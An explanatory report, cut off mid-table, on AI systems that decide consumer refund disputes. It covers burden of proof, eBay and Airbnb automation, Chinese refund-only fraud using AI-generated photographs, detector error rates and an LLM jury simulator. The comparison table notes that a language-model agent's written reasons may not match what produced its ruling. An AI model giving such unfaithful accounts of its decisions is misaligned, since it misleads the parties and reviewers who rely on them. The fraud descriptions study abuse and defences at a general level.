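# AI agents that decide consumer disputes: evidence, fairness and the right to human review

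## How consumer disputes are decided and where AI comes in

A consumer dispute is a disagreement between a buyer and a seller or service provider over a purchase, usually about a refund, a replacement or who was at fault. Shops, marketplaces, payment firms and dispute bodies settle millions of these disputes, most of them over sums too small to justify hiring a lawyer. The people who decide them apply a policy, which is the firm's or dispute body's written rules. Some organisations now give part of that work to an AI adjudicator, an AI system that decides the dispute or drafts the decision. The term excludes chatbots that only answer questions or help one side argue.

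### One kettle and the people who might rule on it

Suppose a buyer in Ireland pays 60 euros for a kettle from a small trader on an online marketplace. The buyer says it arrived with a cracked base, but the trader says it was undamaged when it left the shop.

The trader's own support desk decides first, and it has the most obvious stake in the outcome, because the trader pays for any refund. It applies the shop's returns policy, subject to consumer law. Under the European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011), the trader normally bears the risk of damage, including damage by a courier, until the buyer physically has the goods. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/771* (2019) also makes the trader liable for any fault that existed at delivery and shows up within two years. The buyer first chooses between repair and replacement, and can end the contract and get the money back if the trader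 refuses or fails to put things right, or if the fault is serious enough. Both directives cover only business sellers, so a buyer in a dispute with a private individual depends much more on the marketplace's policy.

Many claims go no further than this first stage. In *Building Trust in Ecommerce Through Online Dispute Resolution*, the law professor Amy Schmitz describes a "squeaky wheel system" in which firms reserve remedies for the few customers who keep complaining, while the staff who answer everyone else often lack the authority to offer anything.

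If the desk refuses, the buyer can turn to the marketplace's guarantee. According to eBay's *Returns, missing items, and refunds for buyers*, the buyer of a damaged item can attach up to ten images, and the seller then has three business days to fix the problem before eBay's staff or systems decide. Either side can appeal within 30 days, but only with new information, and eBay normally gives a final answer to a buyer's appeal within 48 hours. For British customers, Amazon's guarantee covers damaged goods for 90 days after the last delivery date, according to its *What is the A-to-z Guarantee?* page. The marketplace has an interest in keeping both the buyer and the seller as customers, though it usually pays the buyer with the seller's money.

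A buyer who paid by card can also use chargeback, in which the buyer disputes the payment and the bank reverses it. Card companies first designed it for fraud and later extended it to ordinary disputes with traders, according to ECC-Net's *Chargeback in the EU/EEA*. European Consumer Centre France's *"Chargeback" procedure to obtain a refund* describes how the buyer's bank and the trader's bank run the procedure under set rules and strict deadlines. Visa, Mastercard and American Express set those rules. Chargeback is not a legal right, according to the British consumer site MoneySavingExpert, which puts the usual time limit at 120 days. Banks do have legal duties to investigate some disputed payments. The buyer's bank has reason to please its customer and little to lose if the trader's side pays, but the trader can contest the chargeback with evidence. The buyer cannot pursue a chargeback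 and an eBay case at once, because eBay closes its own case when a payment dispute opens.

Third parties with no financial stake in the sale can decide disputes that go beyond the banks. An alternative dispute resolution (ADR) entity is an approved body that settles consumer disputes outside court, applying consumer law and its own procedural rules. An arbitrator is a private judge whose authority comes from the parties' contract. Sellers also take disputes beyond the banks. In *DRN-6195491*, a case from Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, a seller complained that eBay had told her she had a strong case, then found for the buyer, leaving her with neither the item nor the money.

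The last option is the small-claims court, where a judge or court officer applies the law and can make an order that binds both sides. Hardly anyone goes there over a low-value purchase such as a kettle. Schmitz observes that people lack the time, money and patience even for small-claims proceedings, and that arbitration fees can exceed the sum at issue. So the shop, the marketplace or the bank effectively decides most disputes over low-value purchases, and each has some commercial interest in the outcome.

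### The stages of a decision

Deciding a consumer dispute involves the same stages whoever decides it, and different stages suit different kinds of software. A fixed rule is an if-then instruction that a programmer wrote. A trained classifier is a statistical model trained on past cases to sort new ones. A language-model agent is a system built on a model that reads and writes ordinary language, and it can also use tools such as an order database or a payment system.

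| Stage | In the kettle case | Fixed rule | Trained classifier | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | "It arrived broken" | Checks the deadline and the menu option | Sorts free text by type of claim | Reads the message and asks for what is missing |
| Evidence | Photographs, tracking, messages, account history | Looks up a tracking status | Scores the account for fraud risk | Gathers records and reads them together |
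| Finding of fact | Was the base cracked on delivery? | Works if one record settles it | Estimates a probability | Weighs the two accounts |
| Application of policy | Does the guarantee cover it? | Works for yes-or-no conditions | Copies past outcomes without reading the policy | Applies the policy's text to the facts |
| Remedy | Replacement, full refund or part refund | Pays a preset amount | Predicts the usual remedy | Proposes one, or pays it |
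| Reasons | Why the buyer or trader lost | Fills in a template | Lists the factors behind the score | Writes an explanation, which may not match what produced the result |
| Appeal | A new photograph arrives | Checks the time limit | Flags cases that look doubtful | Reads the enlarged file again |

Human review means reconsideration by a person who has the authority and the information to change the outcome, so an AI agent rereading the file does not count. European data-protection law gives people a right to human review in some cases.

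Tsurel, Doron and colleagues (2020), in *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction*, studied eBay, whose resolution centre was then handling more than 60 million disputes a year. Human arbitrators there followed a decision tree, and eBay had already automated the easy branches. In one case, the system automatically ruled for the buyer because the parcel's tracking showed no movement and the buyer had not confirmed receipt. Rules of that kind could not decide cases that required reading the messages or checking a buyer's history. One buyer complained that a "large" bag was too small, and the arbitrator ruled for the seller because the listing gave exact measurements. Another said a phone box had arrived empty, and lost because the arbitrator found eight open cases in which that buyer had said the same about similar items.

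The researchers used 72,023 disputes from 2010 to 2019 in which an arbitrator had ruled entirely for one side. Sellers had won 59.6%. The team described each case with 937 features, from the price to the wording of the messages, and trained several classifiers to predict the winner. The best, which combined the output of many small decision trees, agreed with the arbitrator in 86% of cases, compared with 60% for always guessing "seller". It scored 0.94 on the team's main measure, which means that, given one case won by a seller and one won by a buyer, it would correctly rank which the seller was more likely to have won 94% of the time. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that the model would have wrongly awarded about 12% of sellers' wins to the buyer and about 16% of buyers' wins to the seller.

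These results measure how often the model agreed with arbitrators, who can themselves be wrong. eBay assigned one arbitrator to each case because a team leader gave an assurance that arbitrators would mostly agree, but the researchers did not measure whether they did. On appeal, a second arbitrator often reversed the first. The model's accuracy fell from 96% in cases with no appeal to 88% after one appeal and 80% after two. Weighted by how common each group was, these figures average more than 90%, which does not fit the overall accuracy of 86%, so the downward trend is safer to rely on than the exact percentages. The data also left out settlements, partial refunds and rulings on technical grounds, so it lacked the difficult cases that fall between clear wins for either side.

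The information the model relied on is more troubling. A prediction based only on which party had escalated the dispute first scored 0.79. The date on which the seller's account details last changed correlated with the outcome more strongly than the type of claim did. Neither fact has anything to do with whether a kettle was cracked. An honest trader or buyer could lose because their profile resembles those of others who lost. Tsurel and colleagues proposed the model as an aid to arbitrators, who would see the factors behind each prediction and make the ruling themselves. They also acknowledged that people who receive such advice tend to follow it instead of their own judgement.

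A language-model agent can at least read the policy and the messages in the bag case. In *Technology and the Future of Online Dispute Resolution (ODR) Platforms*, a survey for the United Nations trade body, Taborda (2023) called systems that propose a solution without human interaction the most sophisticated and most controversial kind of online dispute resolution.

### Two kinds of error, and who loses when nobody knows

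Any adjudicator, human or machine, sometimes denies a valid claim (a wrongful refusal) or pays an invalid one (a wrongful approval). Reducing one kind of error usually means accepting more of the other.

The evidence in a consumer dispute is often inconclusive. A buyer's photograph of a cracked kettle is little evidence that the kettle was cracked when it was delivered, and an image generator can produce such a photograph. The burden of proof determines which party loses when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. European law puts that burden on the trader for the first year after delivery. A fault that appears in that time is presumed to have existed at delivery unless the trader proves otherwise. The Irish Statute Book contains the same 12-month rule. Member states may extend the period to two years, and in Belgium, according to ECC Belgium's *Two-year legal guarantee*, the trader may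 not ask the buyer for proof at any point in that time. The presumption does not apply where it doesn't fit the nature of the goods or of the fault. A trader might argue that this exception covers a crack caused by a blow, because kettles can easily be damaged that way in a kitchen.

The burden can fall on a seller even without such a statute. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5842713*, a seller disputed what he got back after a refund. The payment firm could not know the item's condition when it was sent or returned. The ombudsman could not find "on balance" that the seller had received a different item, so the refund stood.

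Software that estimates the probability *p* that a claim is valid needs a cut-off for approving it, and the cut-off depends on whose losses the firm counts. Let *A* be the loss from a wrongful approval and *R* the loss from a wrongful refusal. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *A* from approving and *p* × *R* from refusing, so approving has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is above *A* / (*A* + *R*).

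The following numbers are invented. A wrongful approval costs the shop the 60-euro refund. A wrongful refusal costs the shop 20 euros in complaint handling and lost business, and costs the buyer 70 euros, which is the price plus 10 euros for time and trouble. On a marketplace, the seller bears the 60-euro cost of a wrongful approval, and the marketplace loses perhaps 5 euros in the seller's goodwill.

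| Whose losses count | Wrongful approval | Wrongful refusal | Approve above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop only | €60 | €20 | 75% |
| Shop and buyer | €60 | €90 | 40% |
| Marketplace only | €5 | €20 | 20% |
| Marketplace, seller and buyer | €65 | €90 | 42% |

If 100 claims each have a 60% chance of being valid, a shop that counts only its own costs refuses them all, and 60 honest buyers lose a total of 4,200 euros. If the shop also counted the buyers' losses, it would pay all 100 claims and lose 2,400 euros on the 40 invalid ones. A 75% cut-off also shifts the burden of proof to the buyer in practice, regardless of the statute. By contrast, a marketplace that counts only its own costs pays claims that are probably false, at its sellers' expense.

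The example is generous to the shop because it assumes that the shop treats a refund it owes as no loss and money it wrongly keeps as no gain. A shop that counted the 60 euros it kept as a gain would refuse every claim, since 60 is more than 20. Guarantees, chargebacks and courts work partly by making it expensive to refuse every claim.

There is some evidence for the 20 euros. Tsurel and colleagues compared the purchases of 532,552 eBay buyers in the seven weeks before and after a dispute. Buyers who lost bought at 82% of their earlier rate afterwards, compared with 86% for those who won. Some 12% of losers bought nothing after the dispute, compared with 9% of winners. Losers may differ from winners in other ways, so the verdict may not explain the whole gap. The team did not make this comparison for sellers.

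### How far AI decides refunds today

Airbnb has been the most open about its use of AI. The company rolled out an automated agent for guests and hosts in 2025, its finance chief told Fortune (2026). Airbnb said its assistant resolved about 40% of support issues without a human agent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Airbnb三季度营收49亿美元同比增19%，新增120亿美元回购授权* (2026). That was up from 33% in the second quarter, according to analysts cited in Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026). Customer Experience Dive reported a higher second-quarter figure, nearly 45%, but it covers only inquiries that began with the assistant.

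These percentages are shares of support issues in general, including requests for a door code, not of refund disputes. Still, some of the work is plainly adjudication. Chief executive Brian Chesky told analysts that the assistant has to adjudicate difficult issues and decide when to pass a call to a person. According to Rental Scale-Up's *Airbnb and AI*, a trade site's account of the company's remarks, the assistant uses nearly 100 policies and millions of earlier cases.

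Amazon's marketplace is harder to classify. In *A-to-Z Appeals Made Simple*, a staff member, Joey_Amazon, told sellers that guarantee claims are "either auto-granted or manually reviewed". An automatic grant is a solely automated decision, one in which no person has a real influence on the outcome, and on this account claims can be approved automatically but not denied automatically. The staff member did not say whether a fixed rule or an AI model makes the grant. Sellers who replied were sure that the process favours buyers. Several described refunds despite signatures or delivery photographs, and one objected to "heavy reliance on AI-driven case handling". Their complaints show how the process looks to people who lost money in it, but not how often it errs. Amazon's rules normally require the buyer to contact the seller first, except for certain instant refunds.

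eBay sellers can set rules that automatically accept returns or send refunds. eBay has also used AI to find sellers at fault, though over cancelled orders rather than refunds. Value Added Resource's *eBay Uses AI To Detect Sellers Skirting Cancellation Policies* reproduces a notice in which eBay told a seller that AI had made the determination. Such findings count against a seller's rating, and sellers whose rating falls low enough pay extra fees.

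Smaller firms can now buy agents that process refunds. On 30 November 2026, Amazon's cloud business added agent functions, including refund processing, to the customer-service software it sells to other companies, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Payment firms are more hesitant, at least in public. In *When AI Agents Get It Wrong, Who Takes the Call?* (2026), Griefer, president of the processor Maverick Payments, would let agents compile the evidence for a chargeback but wants a person to sign off on the final ruling when the sum is high. By that standard, an agent could decide a dispute over a 60-euro kettle.

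## Refunds without returns and fabricated photographs in China

For several years, Chinese marketplaces have paid many small claims with very little checking under a policy called refund-only, which lets a buyer who complains about an item get the money back and keep the item. Pinduoduo, a discount marketplace, started the policy in 2021 for perishable goods, and by 2023 it was the industry norm for every kind of product, according to TechNode (2025). The policy makes sense for a bruised melon, which nobody could resell and which can cost more to send back than it is worth. It is much less suitable for a pair of shoes, because the seller never gets to inspect them and the buyer's photograph becomes the main evidence.

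### Who approves a claim and who pays for it

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, interviewed merchants and platform workers about how these claims are handled. Much of the process is automatic. One platform worker said that refund-only claims of up to 20 yuan (under 3 euros) were mostly approved automatically. Software also monitors the chat between buyer and merchant, and when it detects certain keywords, it intervenes and often approves the refund. Some merchants said this happened after a few messages, or before they knew there was a dispute.

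Refund approval also depends on the buyer's standing. Trusted accounts are approved quickly, and one merchant said that a normal account's first few requests succeed automatically. In the researchers' comparison of platform policies, Taobao and JD.com rely mainly on the buyer's credit record, while Douyin relies on price.

A person is more likely to see the claim if the item is expensive, the account has asked for unusually many refunds, or the buyer rejects the software's offer. One worker thought that refund-only claims should generally go to a person because they can signal abuse, so practice probably differs between platforms. Human review doesn't necessarily help the merchant. The same worker explained that a case continues only if staff can point to a problem with the evidence and that the buyer otherwise wins by default, which leaves the burden of proof with the merchant.

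The merchant usually bears the loss as well. The worker who described the 20-yuan limit called refunds below it an internal loss, which suggests that some platforms absorb the smallest ones. For larger refunds, the platform has the same incentive to approve the claim as the marketplace in the kettle example.

*啄木鸟消费观察｜“仅退款”换马甲？* (路 and 隋, 2026), a report for China National Radio, describes one such claim. In April 2026 a buyer told a durian seller named Cheng that a 190.71-yuan durian had arrived mouldy. The photograph showed firm flesh on one side and black mould on the other, which Cheng thought implausible after one night in refrigerated transport. His staff asked for a continuous video of both sides, and the buyer refused. The platform approved the refund at about 10:50 a.m. Cheng appealed with a video of the fruit being packed, and the platform had rejected the appeal by about 11:30.

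Cheng then travelled to the next province, searched roadside bins and found his own packaging outside a house. After he made a second trip and reported the case to the police twice, the buyer admitted that the photograph was fake and spent seven days in detention. The report doesn't establish whether the buyer used AI. Cheng got back the 190.71 yuan and received 1,000 yuan in compensation, but he had spent more than 5,000 yuan. According to him, the platform said it had believed the photograph because the account was new and had no record of malicious refunds.

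### New rules since 2025

Merchants had been fighting the refund-without-return policy for years. Chinese courts handled about 500 disputes over it between 2021 and July 2024, according to KrASIA. A competition rule that took effect in September 2024 barred platforms from unreasonably restricting merchants' transactions. Regulators also directed Pinduoduo's owner to fix the practice, Wency Chen reported in the South China Morning Post.

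Zhang and colleagues' 2026 comparison still lists refund-only, which lets buyers get their money back without returning the goods, at Taobao, JD.com and Douyin. In April 2025 these three platforms, Pinduoduo and Kuaishou had asked for public comments on new after-sales rules and said they would not intervene in disputes unnecessarily, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025). *China's e-commerce giants revise consumer refund rules* (Fan, 2025) prematurely described this as the end of refund-only, with merchants handling requests made after delivery. Platforms had previously been able to grant these refunds without merchants' consent.

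China's market and internet regulators then issued binding rules, the *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (国家市场监督管理总局、国家互联网信息办公室, 2025), which took effect on 1 February 2026. Mok (2026) translates the title as *Measures for the Oversight of the Rules of Online Trading Platforms*. Article 27 prohibits platforms from forcing merchants, openly or in disguise, to bear the cost of refunds without returns. Merchants can still choose to offer these refunds. Article 21 requires platforms to set the burden of proof fairly and, if they lighten it for one side, to act against people who exploit the lighter burden. Article 19 allows a merchant or consumer whose appeal was handled only by AI to insist on a human decision.

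Nine months later, 路 and 隋 found that several platforms had renamed the policy "refund first" or "refund without return" and had stopped intervening automatically in some situations. Cheng saw little difference. Refund-only claims still made up 3% to 4% of his monthly orders, and the merchant still had to recover the money after the platform had paid it out. One seller's experience can't show how widely platforms are complying. Chen Yinjiang, a consumer-law specialist whom the reporters interviewed, argued that when a platform refunds buyers without strict review and leaves merchants to pursue them, it is forcing merchants to bear the cost in a disguised way. If regulators agree, renaming the policy won't protect the platforms.

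### What merchants and platform workers see

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 29 people, of whom 17 had merchant experience and 13 had platform experience (one had both). The merchants sold food, cosmetics, clothes and general goods, mostly on Taobao and Pinduoduo. Seven of the platform workers had experience at Pinduoduo. The video interviews lasted 48 minutes on average and moved from particular disputes to platform policies. Two researchers coded four transcripts together to agree on a set of themes, then divided the rest.

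The participants described fabrication in four phases of a purchase:

- **Before shipment:** organised groups use AI to give false accounts a believable history, so that screening software treats them as ordinary customers.
- **During the dispute:** buyers submit pictures of invented defects, such as mould on fruit or cracks in a shoe, or forged messages in which the merchant seems to promise a refund. One merchant found that a single doctored picture had supported claims against four shops.
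- **During the return:** software accepts a fabricated picture and pays before the merchant has opened the parcel, which may turn out to contain something else.
- **In communication with the merchant:** buyers threaten to publish the picture with a bad review unless the merchant pays.

Merchants rely mainly on knowledge of their own products to spot fabricated photographs. One doubted a picture of a plastic phone case snapped neatly down the middle. Another rejected a claim about a detached zip because the part was sewn into the garment and couldn't have fallen off a new one. Such checks work less well as image generators improve, and several participants said they could no longer recognise fakes at first glance. They ask colleagues, post pictures in merchants' chat groups or put them through general AI tools, whose answers one merchant found unconvincing. A platform worker said that telling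 a buyer a picture might be AI-made was a stalling tactic, because staff had no way to verify the suspicion.

Technical checks also have gaps. Some workers examine the data that a phone stores with a picture, such as the device and the time, but people can falsify this data and compression can remove it. A reverse image search finds only recycled pictures. Merchants also compare the claim with chat and delivery records, but they can see only a buyer's history with their own shop. Sellers of fresh food often have no record of what a particular item looked like when it shipped, and Cheng's first appeal failed despite a good packing video. Some buyers damage the item themselves, so the photograph is genuine and no image check will expose the fraud.

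Money explains much of the rest, because accepting a claim they disbelieve can be rational for everyone involved. A fruit seller put the profit on an order at about one yuan, far less than the time needed to contest a refund was worth. Twelve of the 17 merchants complained that proving their side was far more burdensome than making a claim was for the buyer, and 11 described working to avoid bad reviews and platform penalties. One platform worker risked losing a bonus for responding too slowly, while another said that nobody got a reward for stopping a fraud.

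The interviews can't show how often any of this happens. The researchers recruited people who had dealt with refund fraud and relied on their memories, without checking the disputes against platform records. Successful fakes are missing from these accounts because the merchants never noticed them, while some of the "fakes" that merchants remember may have been honest photographs of odd damage. Cheng's 3% to 4% isn't a fraud rate, because it covers all his refund-only claims, including justified ones.

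### How well people and software recognise a synthetic photograph

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested whether people can tell real photographs from synthetic ones. They collected 200 real photographs like those submitted in civil disputes, including spoiled food, damaged electronics and receipts. Six image generators each produced a counterpart to every photograph, making 1,200 synthetic images. The researchers showed 20 images, half of them synthetic, to each of 136 people without forensic training.

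Leaving aside "unsure" answers, the participants were right 64.8% of the time. They rejected 35.8% of the real photographs and accepted 34.6% of the synthetic ones. They recognised 93.0% of the images generated by Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those generated by Gemini-3-Pro-Image, no better than guessing. They did worst on real receipts, rejecting 51.3%, often because they mistook creases and warped paper for generator errors. Looking longer didn't seem to help. The fastest fifth of answers were 72.0% accurate and the slowest fifth 60.6%, probably because people spent longer on the hard images. Unlike a support worker handling an ordinary claim, the participants all knew that some images were synthetic.

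The same researchers tested four general AI models from late 2025: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B. None called a real photograph synthetic, but they caught only 32% to 58% of the synthetic images and, on average, only 5.9% of those made by Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Consulting several models has limited benefit, because all four missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic images. People were often right about images that most of the models got wrong, but both groups misjudged the same 15.2% of the images.

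Newer models do better but are still not accurate enough to settle a dispute. In *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues ran 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best overall result, catching 60.0% of the AI images and wrongly flagging 1.57% of the genuine photographs. FakeVLM, a model built to detect AI images, caught 66.5% but wrongly flagged 49.53% of the genuine photographs.

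Another specialised detector, PE-518, averaged 95.0% across eight older benchmarks but scored 60.6% on this one. Both figures give equal weight to accuracy on AI images and on genuine photographs. Scores from clean test sets may therefore mislead a platform choosing a detector. The new benchmark is an imperfect guide too, because it consists largely of news and social-media images, and detectors may make different errors on a customer's blurred picture of a parcel.

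Small edits are particularly hard to detect, and a dishonest buyer may need only to add a crack to a real photograph of a kettle. Yu and colleagues found the originals of 20 edited pictures. For 17 of the 20 pairs, most detectors accepted both versions as genuine. In one case, somebody had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 detectors both accepted the original and rejected the edit.

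Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found the same weakness in two commercial detectors, Hive Moderation and Sightengine. Both scored over 90% on a standard set of AI edits but about 55% on a harder set, where guessing would score 50%. They caught only 10% and 12% of the harder edits. The accuracy of 153 human volunteers fell from 63.8% to 56.2%.

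### How many honest buyers would a detector accuse?

Suppose that a platform receives 10,000 claims with one photograph each, and that 2% of the photographs are fabricated. The 2% is an assumption, because nobody has published a reliable figure. At that rate, 200 claims contain fabricated photographs and 9,800 come from honest buyers. The table applies the error rates that Yu and colleagues measured for software and Tan and colleagues measured for untrained people.

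| Who checks | Catches | False-alarm rate | Fabrications caught, of 200 | Honest buyers accused, of 9,800 | Honest share of those accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.57% | 120 | 154 | 56% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.3% | 3.13% | 115 | 307 | 73% |
| Average of ten visual detectors | 27.6% | 11.60% | 55 | 1,137 | 95% |
| Untrained people | 65.4% | 35.8% | 131 | 3,508 | 96% |
| FakeVLM | 66.5% | 49.53% | 133 | 4,854 | 97% |

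Even the best detector accuses more honest buyers than dishonest ones. Its false-alarm rate is low, but it applies to 49 times as many people. In general, if *b* is the share of photographs that are fabricated, *r* the share of fabrications that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then the share of accusations that are correct is

*b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

With *b* at 2% and *r* at 60%, a platform that wanted 19 in 20 accusations to be correct would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.064%, or one honest buyer in roughly 1,550. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, the platform would have to test more than 4,600 genuine photographs without a single mistake. Yu and colleagues used 638 genuine photographs. Tan and colleagues' four models made no mistakes on 200 each, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%.

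The answer depends heavily on the assumption that 2% of photographs are fabricated, and the true rate is unknown. If the rate were 10%, the same Gemini model would correctly flag 600 fabrications and wrongly flag photographs from 141 honest buyers, so about four flags in five would be correct. A platform could reasonably trust a flag more in a category where it had established that fakes were common, but it could not establish the rate from merchants' impressions.

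A flag still raises the chance that a photograph is fabricated from 2% to 44%, while a pass lowers it only to 0.8%. Whether the platform should pay a flagged claim depends on whose losses it counts. If every genuine photograph supports a valid claim, a flagged claim has a 56% chance of being valid. The shop in the kettle example would refuse that claim if it counted only its own costs (a 75% cut-off), but pay it if it also counted the buyer's (a 40% cut-off). Asking for more evidence is better than either refusing or paying on the flag alone.

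### Remedies and what they ask of honest buyers

The least demanding request is for more pictures or a video from several angles. A platform worker told Zhang and colleagues that people who submit fakes usually can't produce them, because AI images of the same object from different angles tend to be inconsistent. This may change as image generators improve. An honest buyer who still has the item can comply in a few minutes, but one who has thrown away rotten fruit cannot, and merchants already regard "I threw it away" as a warning sign. Platforms could reduce this problem by telling buyers when they open a claim to keep the item until the claim is settled. Demanding a video of the parcel being opened is harsher, since few people film their deliveries in case of a dispute, and one merchant said that most customers decline.

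Provenance records require less effort from the buyer when they work. The C2PA standard, known to users as Content Credentials, attaches a cryptographic record of a picture's origin to the file, and Google's SynthID puts a hidden mark in images that Google's tools generate. Tan and colleagues point out that some generators add neither and that people can remove the marks. A missing record therefore doesn't show whether a picture is real or generated. If a platform required one anyway, honest buyers with older phones would lose claims that other buyers would win.

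Requiring a return lets the merchant inspect the item. One merchant said it also separates buyers who want a working product from those who only want money; the customers this merchant suspected had refused both exchanges and returns. But honest buyers have to repack the item, take it to a collection point and wait for the refund. Returning a melon makes no sense, and postage on cheap goods can exceed their price, which is why platforms adopted refund-only. Returns are also open to cheating. 路 and 隋 describe a merchant whose customer sent back a packet of cotton swabs instead of a Bluetooth speaker. A parcel station had accepted the package, the platform had automatically refunded the buyer, and the merchant hadn't filmed himself opening it.

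A shared database would have exposed the picture that somebody used against four shops. Zhang and colleagues suggest that platforms exchange anonymised signals and digital fingerprints of suspect images instead of customers' personal data. Ten of the 29 participants thought privacy rules were an obstacle to such a system. It would require nothing of most honest buyers, but it could seriously harm the few it lists by mistake. If a platform added every flagged account in the Gemini example, more than half of the accounts added would belong to honest people, whom other shops would then distrust too. Listing only images that appear in several unrelated claims would be much safer, but it would miss every new fabrication.

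These burdens suggest starting with the least demanding check. A platform can run a reverse image search without troubling anyone, ask for a video if something looks wrong, and require a return only when the item is durable and worth the postage. Chen Yinjiang proposed something similar to 路 and 隋, with checks that vary by price and type of goods and a person to examine suspected forgeries. The platform would have to pay that person, an expense it now avoids by leaving the investigation to people like Cheng.

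### When the customer is the victim

Sellers and hosts submit photographs too. In August 2025 the Guardian reported on a woman who had rented a Manhattan flat through Airbnb and moved out early. Her host then claimed about £12,000 for damage, including a cracked coffee table. She denied it and said the pictures had been manipulated, possibly with AI, pointing to differences between two photographs of the same table. Airbnb reviewed the photographs and told her to pay £5,314. After the Guardian asked about the case, Airbnb accepted her appeal and eventually refunded the £4,269 she had paid for her stay.

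The report did not establish how the host had made the pictures. Like Cheng, the guest was accused based on a photograph of something she could no longer inspect or film. Airbnb could have asked the host for a video of the table before billing the guest, and filming it would have taken a few minutes.

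## Predicting the verdicts of marketplace juries

Some marketplaces ask their users to settle disputes. Volunteers read what the buyer and seller have submitted and vote for one of them, and the marketplace then pays the winner. eBay's Indian site tried this in 2008 for arguments about feedback, and Alibaba opened a jury for its shopping sites in 2012, according to *Crowd-Judging on Two-Sided Platforms* (Kwan, Yang and Zhang, 2024). Alibaba's jurors had completed 16 million cases by the end of 2018. Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu, uses panels of 17 volunteers, according to Sixth Tone's *Eat, Click, Judge*.

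In *CyberJurors*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,000 disputes that such panels had decided on a second-hand marketplace they do not name. They published the cases as a test set called VerdictBench and built an AI adjudicator, also called CyberJurors, to predict the verdicts. Their main argument for automation is that recruiting 17 volunteers typically takes several days. Panels can be faster, though. On Taobao, Alibaba's largest marketplace, Kwan and colleagues found a median time of 73 minutes when a side needed seven votes to win, and 22 hours when it needed 16.

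### The 6,000 disputes

Fourteen volunteers who had served as jurors gave the researchers 8,471 cases between May and December 2025. The researchers kept 6,000 after removing duplicates and cases with missing files. In each case, the buyer and seller had taken turns submitting text, images and videos. The platform had then picked 17 anonymous jurors at random, who voted and gave their reasons separately, and the side with more votes won.

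The files average 14 images each, and about a third include video. Buyers submitted 5.5 pieces of evidence on average and sellers 2.5, but the researchers saw no sign that submitting more helped either side.

Sellers won 62.6% of the disputes. Their share was highest for virtual goods and services (75.9%) and much lower for digital devices and appliances (55.9%). Sun and colleagues suggest that sellers know the platform's conventions better and keep better records. Buyers of second-hand goods also have to accept some wear, which probably helps sellers. Taobao's juries were kinder to buyers, giving sellers only 41% of the votes in an average case.

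Jurors often disagreed. Only 13.9% of the verdicts were unanimous, and 9.1% were decided by nine votes to eight. The 14 volunteers had voted with the winning side 80.3% of the time. This figure is slightly inflated because their own votes counted towards the result.

### How CyberJurors decides who is at fault

In the paper's main example, a buyer paid 900 yuan (a little over 100 euros) for a vacuum cleaner and complained when it arrived that it did not charge properly. The seller had a video of it charging normally before the sale. The buyer's video showed the battery at 2% and a flashing indicator light. The human jury voted ten to seven in the buyer's favour.

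CyberJurors runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, which plays all 17 jurors. Each simulated juror works through the case in four stages:

1. It reads the text and identifies each side's demands and the point in dispute, which here is whether the vacuum charged properly.
2. It chooses the piece of evidence most likely to matter, inspects it and notes any useful detail, such as the 2% reading. It can do this up to three times for the buyer and three times for the seller, and stops early if the evidence seems sufficient.
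3. It sets the two sides' clues against each other and lists contradictions, strengths and weaknesses. The seller's video shows normal charging, while the buyer's shows a nearly empty battery immediately after delivery.
4. It applies a set of written rules and votes, giving reasons.

The simulated jurors then confer. Each has an invented identity, with an age, an occupation and a temperament, and "follows" certain other jurors, whose latest verdicts it can read. It also receives a summary of the whole panel's arguments and up to three short rules from the most similar past case. A language model wrote these rules by condensing the reasons human jurors gave in earlier disputes. Voting ends after three rounds, or sooner if more than 80% of the panel (at least 14 of the 17 jurors) agrees.

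The second stage has two weak points. The model uses the text accompanying each item to choose what to inspect, so it can miss a decisive detail that neither party thought to describe. It also receives at most 30 evenly spaced frames of any video. For a one-minute video, that is one frame every two seconds, so a flashing light could easily look steady.

Even a perfect reading of both videos wouldn't establish why the vacuum failed. The courier may have damaged it, the fault may have been intermittent, or the buyer may have used the wrong charger. A battery at 2% may only need charging, and a flashing light means a fault on some appliances and ordinary charging on others. A prompt complaint makes it less likely that the buyer damaged the vacuum through long use, but it doesn't distinguish between the other explanations.

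According to Sun and colleagues, the jury supported the buyer because the platform's conventions favour a buyer who reports a defect immediately, even if the seller has proof from before the sale. In other words, the jurors applied a burden of proof. The written rules given to CyberJurors instead favour the seller, allowing a refund only when the buyer has "conclusive evidence". Most of the other rules also protect sellers, including one that rejects claims from buyers who did not read the listing and chat carefully, even if the description was sparse.

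### Do the models beat a fixed guess?

Sellers won 1,258 of the 2,005 disputes in the test portion of VerdictBench, so a program that always ruled for the seller would be right 62.7% of the time. The table compares every system with that baseline. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's accuracy and recall figures.

| System | Accuracy | Points above or below "always seller" | Sellers' wins matched | Buyers' wins matched |
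|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rule for the seller | 62.7% | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| **Single models, text only** | | | | |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 63.4% | +0.7 | 48% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.8% | −1.9 | 46% | 86% |
| Qwen-Plus | 60.6% | −2.2 | 43% | 90% |
| Llama-2-13B | 50.4% | −12.3 | 27% | 90% |
| GLM-4 | 50.2% | −12.6 | 27% | 90% |
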